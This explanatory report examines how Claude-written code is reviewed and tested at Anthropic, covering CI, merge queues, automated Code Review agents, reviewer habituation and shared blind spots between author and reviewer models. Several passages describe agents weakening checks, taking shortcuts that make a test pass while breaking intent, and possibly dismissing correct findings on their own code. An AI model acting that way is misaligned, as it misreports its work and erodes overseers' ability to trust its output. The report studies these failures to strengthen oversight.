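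Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely cause, with reviewers checking less after a run of changes without problems. The pull requests hadn't become shorter, and approval of code written by people in the same projects fell during those months. A reviewer's experience with agents also predicted approval better than the date did, which is some evidence against the idea that the agents had simply improved.

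This evidence isn't conclusive, because reviewers gained experience over the same months that the agents improved. If the code did get better, reviewers would have found less to criticise and approved more of it, which is the pattern in the data. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The typical wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, so the reviewers may just have been busier. Claude Code accounts for less than 2% of the reviews.

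Newer figures from AI projects also show reviewers commenting less per line of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked open-source projects for AI research and development, which are probably the closest public parallel to an AI company's work. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on pull requests with traceable AI use as they had on all pull requests in early 2024. On pull requests without traceable AI use, they wrote 46% as many.

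The fall in both groups suggests that reviewers aren't reacting only to the AI label. Some pull requests in the second group must contain AI-written code that nobody declared. The calculation counts at most 20 comments per reviewer on each pull request, so the ratio would fall if changes became longer, even if reviewers were just as thorough.

In surveys, programmers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked 239 practitioners about changes that had already passed CI. About 52% would probably accept a person's refactoring without further explanation, but only 20% would accept an AI's. Even for documentation, the shares were 85% and 67%. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which also surveyed 239 practitioners, found that most initially trusted AI-written pull requests less. They gave more weight to the size of the change and the expertise of the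 person who had prompted the AI than to the usual clues about an author. These answers describe how people think they review, perhaps when they have enough time.

### How far this applies to Anthropic

An open-source maintainer often reviews code from strangers, may not know what they wanted, and can ignore a pull request without consequences. At Anthropic, the engineer who asked Claude for a change is a colleague who can explain its purpose and will still be there when it breaks. According to Google's book chapter on code review, reviewers at Google are also often on the author's team, and the chief benefit of review is making sure other engineers can understand the code. Shared knowledge makes the purpose of a long change easier to grasp, but it could also make it easier to approve a colleague's work without reading it.

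For these reasons, the 61% figure from open-source projects is a poor guide to what happens inside Anthropic. The estimates of reading time should apply better there, because they depend on how fast people read and how much they can remember.

The closest published comparison is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of an unnamed software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers mainly used Claude Code by the end, and the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

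The number of pull requests roughly tripled from its early 2025 level, but the number of human reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Almost all of that drop was in reviews with a written comment, which fell from 39% of pull requests to 21%, while the share approved silently stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved twice as many as before. AI reviewers checked 84% of the company's pull requests, up from 19%.

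The number of changes explains this better than distrust of AI or too much faith in it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, people were as likely to review the AI-written ones as the others, and the AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. Osmani also cites a Faros AI finding that merges without any review rose by 31% as teams used more AI, though Faros sells products to companies with this problem.

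The company's median pull request was also short, though it grew from 35 lines to 61. A reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would finish 61 lines in about nine minutes. A 2,500-line change from Krieger's team is about 40 times as long.

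## How is Claude-written code tested before and after it is merged?

If people read less of the code, more depends on automatic tests. In October 2026, Wang published the steps a change to Claude Code goes through between an engineer's machine and public release. Claude tests its own work first, CI and a merge queue test it again, and after the merge Anthropic's staff use the new version before customers do. These steps are good at catching code that crashes or breaks an existing feature, but worse at catching code that runs smoothly and does the wrong thing, especially when Claude wrote the tests too.

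Suppose the theatre follows the same route for its reserved seating, and its 2,500-line pull request includes 1,100 lines of tests. The new code still has the fault described earlier. It holds a seat for ten minutes, but group bookings work only if the seat stays held until the customer pays.

### Before the pull request

The Claude Code team gives Claude checks it can run, such as tests, a build (which turns source code into a working program) or a comparison of a screenshot with the design, and asks it to show the output. An engineer can tell from the output how many tests ran and whether Claude skipped any, which she couldn't learn from a message saying only that everything passed. Claude also runs a linter, which looks for suspicious or untidy code without running it.

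In the theatre's case, the build would probably fail if Claude had used a function that doesn't exist. A test that sells seat B12 twice would show whether the second customer gets an error. Claude might notice from a screenshot that the seating plan covers the "Pay" button on a narrow screen, though a screenshot can't show what happens when two people press the button at once.

These checks all miss the group booking fault. Claude's test of the hold passes because a seat becomes free after ten minutes, and its test of group bookings passes because it reserves thirty seats and pays immediately. Even a trial booking on the running site would probably succeed, because an agent can enter thirty names in a few seconds.

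### CI and the merge queue

The required CI checks for Claude Code cover style, data types, tests on several platforms, the build, and packaging, which puts the program into the form that users install. The type check would catch one part of the seating code passing the text "twelve" to another part that expects a number. Tests on several platforms could reveal that the seating plan works on an iPhone but crashes on Android.

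CI also runs on fresh machines, so it catches code that worked only because of a file on the engineer's laptop. But for the new feature, it mostly reruns the 1,100 lines of tests that Claude's code has already passed. The older tests are more valuable because they can show that the change has broken an existing feature, for example that adding reserved seating has broken gift vouchers.

An agent often deals with failing checks. Osmani's *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (2026) describes a command, /ship, that watches a pull request for up to seven days and works on failing checks, merge conflicts and reviewers' comments. The agent could make a check pass by weakening it. The command doesn't commit changes to files that set rules, including the folder where GitHub projects keep their CI settings, so an engineer has to commit those. Ordinary test files aren't among the guide's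 examples of protected files, and an agent often has good reason to edit them.

Claude's automated review and a separate security pass must also have no unresolved findings, and riskier changes need approval from one or two people. The change then joins the merge queue, which applies it to the latest shared code and runs the checks again.

The second run is necessary because the first may be out of date. Suppose a colleague converts all the theatre's prices from pounds to pence the same afternoon. Her change and the seating change each pass CI, and they touch different files, so Git reports no conflict. But with both merged, a £25 seat would sell for 25 pence. The queue will catch this only if a test compares the amount charged with the correct price.

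Running everything twice takes a lot of computing. If the checks take ten minutes and the queue handles one change at a time, it can merge only 144 changes a day. Anthropic's monorepo took in about one change every three seconds on its busiest day. A queue at that pace has to test many changes at once and, when a group fails, find the one that caused the failure. Anthropic now lists builds and CI among its main bottlenecks.

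### After the merge

Merged code isn't necessarily in use. The Claude Code team puts a typical change behind a feature flag and turns it on for Anthropic's employees first. The change then goes to users on the "latest" release channel, and later to those on the "stable" channel. At the theatre, box-office staff would try reserved seating while customers still saw the old page.

In Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, explained that Anthropic offers a new feature to the public only after it has a certain number of active users inside the company and enough of them keep using it. This is a good test of whether people want the feature and whether it annoys them, but a weaker test of how it works for people unlike Anthropic's staff, such as a customer with an old laptop. The box office has a similar problem, because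 its clerks know the system and can enter a school party in four minutes.

A gradual release reaches more varied users, but it can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose the theatre gets 40 group bookings a week, and four of them take longer than ten minutes. If 5% of customers have the new page, one of these slow bookings will go through it every five weeks on average. Even then, the fault appears only if somebody else wants the same seats. A trial of a few days would limit the damage from this fault but probably wouldn't find it.

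The team also needs to know how the system normally behaves. In a talk written up as *How Anthropic Builds* (2026), Krieger recalled being told in Instagram's first week, when its servers were struggling, that engineers should start measuring before anything breaks, because otherwise they have no baseline to compare a failure with. If the theatre has never counted abandoned group bookings, it won't notice that they have doubled.

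When something goes wrong, the author and the engineer on call can switch off the flag, revert the change or repair the fault with another change ("fix forward"). Switching off a flag is quick, but it doesn't undo what the code has already done, so two customers may still hold tickets for seat B12. If the new code has stored bookings in a new format, the old code may not be able to read them. Rollback therefore works best for faults that show up quickly and do little lasting harm.

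Flags also make testing harder, because each one creates two versions of the program. Ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations, and nobody tests them all. Teams tend to leave old flags in place. According to InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026), Uber used a system with AI agents to remove more than 16,000 flags it no longer needed, along with over a million lines of code.

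### Which steps were in place in early 2026?

Some of these steps certainly existed when Krieger spoke of "scaffolds" in February. Wolff's *Engineering at AI Speed*, a talk at QCon San Francisco 2025, described how the Claude Code team tried out features on itself and quickly withdrew those that didn't work. Krieger had already mentioned the company's merge queue on Lenny's Podcast. By March, Anthropic was running its automated reviewer on nearly every pull request. The company almost certainly had CI too.

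The other evidence dates from after the February talk. In an interview with Every, Krieger described his rule that Claude must run a feature before opening a pull request. In July, Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar told Willison that the team adds a test whenever something fails, and that Claude can test Claude Code by operating it. Wang's October article describes the full sequence, including the repeated checks in the queue, the flags and the two release channels.

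The team may have used most of these steps for years, since flags and gradual releases have long been common in the software industry, but the balance between the steps had changed. Wu said in July that the team had started by having people review everything and had spent more than six months reducing that review, so people were probably still reading more of the code in February. Labs, the team Krieger was describing, may also have had a different routine from the Claude Code team.

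### Why Claude needs a way to check its own work

An agent with a test can run its code, read any error, fix it and try again before a person gets involved. Osmani says in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (2026) that an engineer who must check everything herself can keep only one or two Claudes busy, but with automatic checks she can run dozens or hundreds.

He reports that in an internal Anthropic test, having a separate grader compare Claude's work with a list of requirements raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The test involved generating structured files, and "up to" means that most of the gains were smaller, so the figure is only a rough guide to the effect on large code changes.

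How much the loop helps depends on how many wrong attempts the test catches. Suppose Claude gets a task right 70% of the time and keeps trying until its work passes a test that accepts all correct work and catches 80% of wrong attempts. Of every 100 attempts, 70 correct ones and 6 wrong ones pass, so about 8% of the accepted work is wrong, compared with 30% without the test. If the test catches only 20% of wrong attempts, 24 wrong ones pass and 26% of the accepted work is wrong, but Claude would report success just as it would with the better test.

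A failed test also has to give the agent useful information. The message "Timeout after 30 seconds" gives it little, whereas a screenshot of a payment form that never loaded helps it find the fault. Osmani warns that if a test sometimes fails for no reason, the agent learns to rerun it rather than fix the code. Slow tests lead agents to test several changes together, which makes it harder to find the one that caused a failure.

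Claude doesn't test everything it writes. Claude Code's built-in instructions used to require it to verify every change to what users see. Wu said the team had relaxed this rule because changing a few words on a button may not justify starting the whole app. With the newest models, Claude has more freedom to judge when a trial run is worthwhile. This saves time on trivial edits, but a change that only looks trivial may now reach CI without a trial run.

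### When the tests share the code's mistake

The weak point is that Claude often writes both the code and the tests. In *Agentic Verification* (2026), Osmani points out that a test can pass while the feature is broken because the agent and the test "share a misunderstanding". He also expects agents to invent examples that suit their own logic. At the theatre, Claude assumed that people pay soon after choosing their seats. It based its group booking tests on the same assumption, so another thousand lines of them would probably pass too.

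A second copy of Claude might not help much. A programmer who blogs as paddo has models redo real changes from a working codebase and grades the results with the tests from the original fix. In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), he reports that Anthropic's Opus model failed the same two tests on one change in all four attempts, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. This is one change in one person's collection, but it suggests that a model's mistakes can be consistent. In that case, trying again helps less than the calculation above implies, and a test written by the same model could easily miss the same mistakes.

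Agents can also meet a target in a way that nobody wanted. *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (Niko Matsakis, 2026) describes them as persistent but prone to taking shortcuts. Suppose the theatre's engineer notices the group booking fault, writes a test for it and tells an agent to make the test pass. The agent could extend every hold to 24 hours. The test would pass, but anybody could then block the whole theatre for a day without paying. Matsakis and Osmani both argue from experience, and neither measures how often agents do this.

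Some remedies base the tests on something other than the code. Osmani's first choice is end-to-end tests, which go through the whole program as a user would, from choosing a seat to seeing the confirmation. He suggests keeping a "feature map", a list of what users can do, how they do it and what should happen. If the box-office manager adds to the map that a teacher may take half an hour to enter her class, an agent can write a test from that sentence without relying on what the code does. End-to-end tests are slow and fail at random more often than small tests, so he recommends only a few.

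In a property test, a tool chooses the examples instead of the agent. The engineer states a rule that must always hold, such as "nobody else can buy a seat in an unfinished group booking", and the tool generates thousands of cases to try to break it. If the tool is set up to include delays, it could find the fault and reduce it to its shortest form: one customer reserves a seat, eleven minutes pass, and another customer buys it. But the engineer has to think of the rule. If she asks an agent to supply it, the agent can repeat the earlier misunderstanding.

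A differential test gives the old and new versions of the code the same inputs and compares the results. The theatre has no older version of reserved seating, but it could check that ordinary ticket orders still produce the same prices and emails.

Matsakis proposes that when an agent decides the tests are sufficient for a requirement, it should have to save a file with its reasons and the material it relied on. CI can't check whether the reasons are sound, but it can confirm that the file exists and that the material hasn't changed since. If the theatre later changes its rule on group bookings, CI fails until an agent has looked at the question again. Other agents can reread old reasons and may find something the first one overlooked.

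People can review the tests too. At 400 lines an hour, the theatre's 1,100 lines of tests would take two and three-quarter hours. A list of the situations they cover would be much shorter, and might be enough to prompt somebody to ask about slow customers. *how i handle automated programming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another approach for complex features, in which Claude writes a script that calls the real code and the author reviews the outputs instead of the code. A box-office manager who can't program could review a list of sample bookings in the same way.

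### A port of 200,000 lines in a weekend

Krieger gave a much larger example in *How Anthropic Builds*. Labs had a Python project of a couple of hundred thousand lines. Moving it to another language, TypeScript, would let the team deploy it better with Bun, a program that runs TypeScript. Krieger said his earlier instincts as an engineer would have been against rewriting that much working software. He set up a workflow for Claude and asked it to port the whole project over the weekend.

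Claude translated the code, read both versions and checked its output repeatedly. Krieger said that by Monday the port was complete, worked and was ready to deploy. A person reading 400 lines an hour would need 500 hours for the Python version alone, so nobody could have compared the two versions line by line in that time.

The account of the talk doesn't describe the checks. They may have included running the original project's tests or sending the same requests to both versions, or they may have relied mostly on Claude's own reading of the code. These would provide very different amounts of evidence. If Claude misread a rule in the Python code and carried the error into TypeScript, it could misread the rule the same way when comparing the two versions.

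A program can work and still behave differently from the one it replaced. Python's standard rounding function turns 2.5 into 2, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, while TypeScript's turns it into 3. Python sorts the numbers 9, 10 and 100 in that order, but TypeScript's default sort treats them as text and puts 9 last. Claude very likely knows about both differences, but in 200,000 lines it has many chances to overlook one. The program would still run, but some bills would be slightly wrong or a list would be in an odd order.

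A differential test would find many such cases, but it can't rule them all out. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests produce identical results, engineers can be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that fewer than about one request in 1,000 would differ. For a service that handles a million requests a day, that could still mean up to about 1,000 different answers daily. The estimate also doesn't cover kinds of request that were missing from the sample, such as those that arrive only at the end of the tax year.

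Shihipar told Willison that he now favours rewrites when there is a good set of tests. He added that a codebase may be the only full description of what a program does, since nobody knows every part of it. His example was Bun, which Anthropic had rewritten in Rust. Staff used Claude Code on the new Bun first, and Willison notes that this version appears to have reached all users on 17 June. The rewrite was therefore in real use among staff before its wider release. Krieger doesn't mention a similar period for the Labs port.

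When asked whether a product could be ported as easily as a tool with extensive tests, Krieger recalled MonkeyType, which Instagram used to record the types of data its running code handled. A team could use such records to guide a port where tests are missing. He thought the harder problem was finding a part of the system that could be ported on its own, so that the team needn't replace everything at once. Porting one part at a time also lets the team compare the new version with the old one and go back more easily. For an experimental product with few users, porting everything at once may be good enough because the team can fix small differences as people find them, but a payment system would need to be ported one part at a time.

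## How does Claude review code that Claude wrote?

Anthropic also uses a system called Code Review, in which Claude reads new code and looks for mistakes that the tests miss. Several Claude agents search a pull request for bugs, other agents check their findings, and the system posts those that pass as comments. Anthropic's staff had used it for months before the company released it to business customers on 9 March 2026, so they were probably already using it when Krieger called Claude a "super tough grader".

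Code Review has caught serious bugs that people would have missed, but Anthropic's figures don't measure how many bugs it misses. Because Claude both writes and reviews the code, it may miss some of its own mistakes.

### How a suspicion becomes a comment

Suppose the theatre's engineer opens her 2,500-line pull request for reserved seating. Anthropic's Code Review tool starts several agents at once, each looking for a different kind of problem, according to its documentation, *Code Review*. The agents can read the rest of the codebase as well as the diff. One might find that the code holds a seat for only ten minutes and that group bookings never renew the hold. Another might identify a possible bug that lets two customers buy seat B12 at the same moment.

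Other agents then check each suspicion against what the code actually does. Wang says that on the Claude Code team, these agents vote on each one. For seat B12, they might find a database rule that allows only one ticket per seat, and reject the suspicion. They would find nothing that renews the hold, so they would keep that finding. The system removes duplicates, ranks the findings by severity and attaches each one to the relevant line of code. The engineer can open a longer explanation of why Claude flagged the line and how it confirmed the problem.

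A finding labelled "Important" is a bug that the author should fix before merging, and a "Nit" is a minor one that can wait. "Pre-existing" means that the bug was in the codebase before the pull request, so the engineer doesn't need to search her own change for the cause. Anthropic reports that Code Review found such a bug for an early customer, the storage software project TrueNAS. The bug was next to the code that a pull request was changing, and it silently wiped the stored encryption keys every time the program synchronised its data.

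By default, the agents look for bugs that would break a live system and ignore formatting and missing tests. A team can change this with an instruction file called REVIEW.md, for example to have the agents report at most five nits or skip generated files.

The reviewers also work with a fresh context. A model's context is the text it is working from, such as its instructions, the files it has opened and the conversation so far. The Claude that wrote the seating code has its plan and reasons in its context, which makes it more likely to find its own decisions sensible, a habit Krieger had complained about. The Claude Code team therefore has a second agent review the diff in a fresh context before the pull request exists.

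However, a fresh reviewer doesn't know what the engineer wanted. In a training course, Anthropic suggests keeping the plan in the repository and having the reviewer compare the code with it. In the course's example, an insurer adds a panel that shows the status of a claim. The panel requests data from an older system every time it redraws. The reviewer flags this because the plan requires the panel to store the data, as the older system can handle only 50 requests a second. A reviewer with only the diff wouldn't know about that limit.

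Large or complex changes get more agents and a deeper reading, while trivial ones get a light pass. By 23 November 2026, teams could also choose a Quick, Standard or Deep review for each repository, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026). The paper announced a set of agents that handle a pull request after an engineer opens it. It warns that the system may miss bugs and security flaws.

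Unresolved findings block a merge on the Claude Code team, but at customers' companies they do so only if a team sets up its CI that way.

### What the launch figures measure

Before Code Review, 16% of pull requests at Anthropic got substantive review comments, so about five out of six went through without one. By the launch in March, 54% got them. Anthropic doesn't define "substantive" or say how many of the comments came from people. A tool that comments on pull requests will raise this share almost automatically, so the increase is better evidence of wider coverage than of better reviews.

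According to Anthropic, Code Review reports findings on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 findings. For pull requests with fewer than 50 changed lines, the figures are 31% and 0.5. The 0.5 average must include pull requests without findings, since any pull request with findings has at least one. If Anthropic calculated both averages the same way, the large pull requests with findings have about nine on average, and the small pull requests with findings have between one and two.

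Long changes get fewer findings per line than short ones. Changes of fewer than 50 lines average half a finding, which is more than 10 per thousand lines. Changes of more than 1,000 lines average 7.5 findings, which is fewer than 7.5 per thousand, and a 2,500-line change with that average would have 3 per thousand. SmartBear found the same pattern in people's reviews at Cisco. In both cases, the cause may be weaker reviews or fewer bugs per line.

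In one example from Anthropic, a one-line change to a live service looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly. A human reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would spend nine seconds on it. Code Review marked the change as critical because it would have broken authentication, the step in which the service checks who is using it. Anthropic fixed the line before the merge, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught the problem alone. This is a single case, chosen by the company that sells the tool, but it shows the kind of bug for which a second reader is most useful.

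Code Review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, with higher prices for larger changes. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, having one read a 2,500-line change at 400 lines an hour costs $625, far more than the average price of Code Review. At the same rates, an engineer could read Google's median change of 24 lines in less than four minutes, for about $6. Code Review may well cost more than that, even with a light pass.

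The price is per review, and a team can have Claude review a pull request again after every push (an upload of new commits), so five pushes would cost $75 to $125. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* reported that some developers doubted whether the price and the wait were practical for teams with many pull requests. In May, Anthropic merged 2,500 changes a day into its monorepo. At $20 each, reviewing that many would cost a customer $50,000 a day. Anthropic pays only for the computing, which presumably costs less.

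### Why a low error rate says little about missed bugs

Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of Code Review's findings as incorrect. This figure doesn't measure how many bugs Code Review misses, because engineers can only mark the findings it posts.

Anthropic's figure measures precision, the share of a reviewer's findings that are right. A team that handles customers' money may care more about recall, the share of bugs that the reviewer finds. Suppose a month's pull requests contain 100 bugs. If a cautious reviewer reports 10 of them and nothing else, engineers mark 0% of its findings as incorrect, but it misses 90 bugs. If a bolder reviewer reports 120 problems and 90 are real, a quarter of its findings are wrong, but it misses only 10 bugs.

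Claude Code gives engineers some control over the trade-off between missed bugs and false alarms. They can run a review on their own machines with the command /code-review and set its effort anywhere from low to max. Osmani explains that low effort shows only the most certain findings, while higher levels add less certain ones. Code Review's checking step has the same trade-off, because it removes false alarms, but if the agents wrongly reject a real bug, the review doesn't show it to the engineer.

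The true error rate may also be higher than 1%, because engineers may not mark every wrong finding. If 100 of 1,000 findings were wrong and engineers marked only 8 of them, the published rate would be 0.8%, but the true rate would be 10%. Anthropic doesn't say how many findings its engineers rated.

To measure recall, a team needs to know about bugs from a source other than the reviewer. According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns each past incident into a test for the reviewer and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the score goes up. This is a good way to learn from misses, such as a bug that passed review in April 2026. But the tests can't include bugs that nobody has noticed yet, and after a lot of tuning the reviewer may do better on old incidents than on new ones.

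The share of bugs caught by other companies' tools varies widely. In one benchmark that Osmani cites, a tool called Greptile caught about 82% of the bugs and its competitor CodeRabbit caught 44%. Greptile also raised more false alarms. Anthropic's launch announcement has no comparable figure for Code Review.

### More than fifty rounds in one night

If one agent reviews a change and another fixes it, they can continue for a long time without a person. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) and paddo both report that the agents went through more than fifty rounds overnight on one of the Claude Code team's pull requests. At the average of 20 minutes each, fifty rounds would take nearly 17 hours, so these must have been quicker than usual. Fifty rounds would cost a customer $750 to $1,250 at the average price.

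According to InfoQ, the team found that the reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. That helps explain why the agents didn't stop. A large codebase has a nearly endless supply of old faults, and each time an agent fixes one, the pull request grows and touches more old code.

Fixes can also create new problems. Suppose the first review has eight findings, and every two fixes lead to one new finding on average. The next rounds then have four, two and one, and the agents finish after about 16 findings in total. If every fix leads to one new finding on average, each round has about eight and the loop never ends.

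The team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. This is sensible because a long run of findings can mean the design is bad. For example, the theatre's agents might extend the hold on the seats to fifteen minutes, then add a warning, then fix the warning's timer, when it would be simpler to hold the seats until the teacher pays or cancels.

The limit can also leave real bugs unfound. The blogger paddo, who has no such limit, had a pull request on which each round found more bugs in the handling of refunds. Many were real, though some may have come from the previous round's fixes. Anthropic suggests a milder rule for its customers, reporting only important findings after the first review, so that a one-line fix doesn't reach a seventh round over style.

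Later rounds may be less reliable too. Vaughan (2026) describes MCR-Bench, which tests AI reviewers over several rounds on the same pull request. Their accuracy fell as the rounds went on, and weaker models got worse sooner. In 32.5% of false alarms, the model reported a defect as new although the author had already fixed it. If Claude has the same weakness, many findings in a fortieth round could be about problems that no longer exist.

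### When the fix is worse than the fault

Even a correct finding can do harm if an agent handles it badly. In *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), the AI company Imbue tested a chain of three agents. The first wrote code, the second reviewed it and the third fixed what the reviewer had found. Imbue used tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming problems from real projects, and scored the code with tests the fixer couldn't see. The reviewer was either Anthropic's Code Review or Imbue's own tool, Vet.

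On average, review and fixing made no statistically significant difference to the scores. In more than 70% of trials the score didn't change, although some of the fixes were useful. In one program, for example, Vet flagged set-up code that ran on every call but only needed to run once. The fixer corrected this, but none of the tests measured it.

On some tasks, the review clearly helped. On one, Claude had added a feature to Ansible, a program for managing servers, and its code passed 22 of 23 tests. Code Review reported two issues. Imbue tried four versions of the fixer, and the code passed all 23 tests after each one.

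Another Ansible task went badly. The first version passed 16 of 17 tests, and Code Review reported a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code. Imbue gave the findings to Sonnet, a less capable Claude model than Opus, which had written the code. With only a short summary of each finding, Sonnet changed four lines and the score stayed the same. With the full explanations, it changed 113 lines across eight files, which Imbue calls overreach, and the code passed only 8 tests.

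Imbue measured overreach across 64 trials by counting the lines that each fixer changed:

| Fixer | What it received | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Opus | Full explanations | 11 | 58 |
| Opus | Summaries | 9 | 52 |
| Sonnet | Full explanations | 46 | 343 |
| Sonnet | Summaries | 19 | 160 |

The long explanations are meant to help engineers judge a finding, but they seem to have given the weaker model enough material to make up its own solution. They affected Opus much less.

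Imbue also tested how often review damages working code, using 15 tasks on which the first agent had passed every test. Vet found issues in 8 of them, and 6 of these were requests for more tests. After the fixes, one of the 15 tasks had got worse. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anything from well under 1% to about 30%.

Imbue first told the fixer to fix the issues. Sonnet's worst failures disappeared when Imbue changed the instructions slightly to let the fixer skip any issues it wasn't confident about. According to Osmani, Claude Code's /ship command similarly fixes only the findings it considers valid. The risk is that Claude will dismiss a correct finding about its own code.

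### Do the author and the reviewers share blind spots?

When Anthropic launched Code Review, one user asked, "Claude is writing the code and Claude is reviewing it ?" The user thought this failed to meet even a minimum safety standard, InfoQ reported. Osmani made a similar but more careful argument in June, before he co-wrote Anthropic's October article on code review. He recommended AI review but warned that models from the same family tend to miss the same things and can confidently agree when they are wrong.

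Suppose five agents review the theatre's pull request, and each has a 30% chance of noticing the group booking fault. If their chances are independent, at least one of them will notice it 83% of the time. If they all notice and miss the same faults, the chance is still 30%. The vote on findings can't recover a fault they all miss, because agents vote only on problems that one of them has already reported.

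Anthropic's methods partly reduce the problem. A reviewer that starts with a fresh context doesn't have the author's reasoning, though it still has the same training. This can be enough to catch a fault, as in Imbue's first Ansible task, where Claude found one in code that Claude had written. Same-model review is therefore a useful check, but it is unclear how much it misses.

Narrow roles should help too. An agent told to think about slow customers will probably notice the ten-minute hold, even if the author never considered them. But somebody has to think of that role. Anthropic said little at launch about what each agent looks for, and the AI researcher Nir Zabari complained about this, according to InfoQ.

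Newer models make fewer mistakes and catch more of the mistakes in code they review. But if a team uses the same new model to write and review code, the remaining mistakes could be ones it is bad at noticing. Having a new model review code that an older one wrote would be more useful.

Some evidence suggests that different reviewers find different things. Osmani cites an engineer who ran four AI review tools, none of them Anthropic's, on 146 pull requests over three and a half weeks. Of the 617 places in the code that the tools flagged, 93.4% were each flagged by only one tool, and none by all four. Osmani concludes that four copies of one model amount to a single reviewer at a higher price.

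The comparison doesn't quite prove that. It counts flagged places, and some of the findings were probably wrong or trivial. Part of the variety may also come from chance rather than from differences between the tools, since a single tool might flag different places on each run. We don't know how much the results would have differed if the engineer had run the same tool four times.

The overlap between two reviewers' findings also gives an estimate of how many bugs both missed. Suppose two independent reviewers find 20 bugs each, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's bugs, so it probably found about half of all the bugs, which makes 40 in total. Together the reviewers found 30, so they missed about 10. Two copies of Claude might agree on 18 of their 20 bugs because they think alike. The same calculation would then give a total of about 22, the number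 they had already found, even if many more remained. Agreement between copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that no bugs remain.

The most direct evidence about Claude comes from paddo, who follows Claude's reviews with one by a model from another company, such as OpenAI's Codex or xAI's Grok. Between 20 September and 27 October 2026, paddo ran 51 of these second reviews. The other model found at least one real bug in 45 of them and at least one serious bug in 29, for a total of 44 serious bugs. One counted a refund twice if the payment service was slow to respond, and another let a user read someone else's files.

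These numbers are rough, as paddo says. The 44 bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews with serious findings. Claude had reviewed at medium effort. Some code also changed between the two reviews, so Claude can't have missed all 44 bugs.

Nobody gave the same changes to Claude a second time, so any second review might have found some of the bugs. Claude also decided which of the other models' findings were real. It rejected about a quarter of them, and if it has a blind spot, it may have rejected some correct ones.

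Other models also consistently miss some things, but a second model is useful because it makes different mistakes, even if it makes just as many. In paddo's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in all four attempts, at every effort level tried, while Sonnet included it in all 80 of its runs. On one change, no model from any company passed.

Some companies already combine models. Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks* describes a system in which Codex and Claude Code separately review the same low-risk change. By contrast, every reviewer in the Claude Code team's published process is Claude, as paddo points out. A second model adds the cost of another review and the work of sorting out its false alarms, but that seems worthwhile for a 2,500-line change to a payment system.

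Having a different model review the code may not help if nobody wrote a requirement down. Osmani notes that models review the code that exists and rarely notice a missing requirement. Claude and Codex might both read the code for the theatre's ten-minute hold and find nothing wrong.

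## How is Claude used to check the security of code?

Many security flaws come from a missing requirement, such as a check nobody thought to ask for. Anthropic has Claude look for these flaws in a project's design, in the code as Claude writes it, and in the pull request. Some of these reviews existed when Krieger spoke on 3 February 2026, and others came later. On 5 February, Anthropic announced that Claude had found more than 500 serious flaws in other people's software. However, outside tests suggest that AI reviewers miss many flaws in new changes.

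### Why working code can be insecure

The theatre's customers can look up a booking at a web address that ends with its number, such as /bookings/1041. The code checks that the visitor has logged in, fetches booking 1041 and shows the name, phone number and seats. It doesn't check that the booking belongs to that visitor. A customer who follows the link in her confirmation email sees her own booking, but if she changes 1041 to 1042, she sees a stranger's. A simple program trying ten numbers a second could copy 50,000 bookings in less than an hour and a half.

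The tests would probably pass. One logs in as a customer and opens her booking, and another confirms that the site turns away a visitor who hasn't logged in. Tests would catch the flaw only if somebody thought to write one that logs in as one customer and requests another's booking.

Staff trials and gradual releases don't help much in finding security flaws either. Customers report ordinary bugs that they run into by accident, but they have no reason to edit the address of a page. An attacker does it on purpose, so a flaw that no honest customer would run into can do harm on the first day.

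The flaw is also hard to see in a diff because the problem is a missing line. A reviewer might notice it only if she remembers that a similar page, such as the one for refunds, does check who owns the booking.

### How often do agents write insecure code?

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models 450 programming tasks based on 150 real security flaws. They removed the affected code from each project and had an agent write it again from a description that didn't mention security. One hidden set of tests checked whether the new code worked, and another ran attacks against it. The models' code worked in 74% to 91% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score for code that both worked and was secure, at only 25%.

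Ordinary code is probably much safer than that. Every task came from a place where programmers had already made a security mistake, and the researchers favoured complicated cases. Some models, including Claude, also reproduced the original project's code from memory, along with its flaw, which is less likely to happen with a company's private code. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model helped write the tasks and was also tested, though it ranked in the middle.

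The differences between types of flaw are more informative. Across the six models, 34% of attempts produced working, secure code when the danger was a memory error, such as writing past the end of a list. The share was 18% for access control, which includes the theatre's booking page, and under 1% for code that could reveal private information. Wu and colleagues suggest that careful programmers check the length of a list without being told to, whereas the description never stated the policy on who may see a booking.

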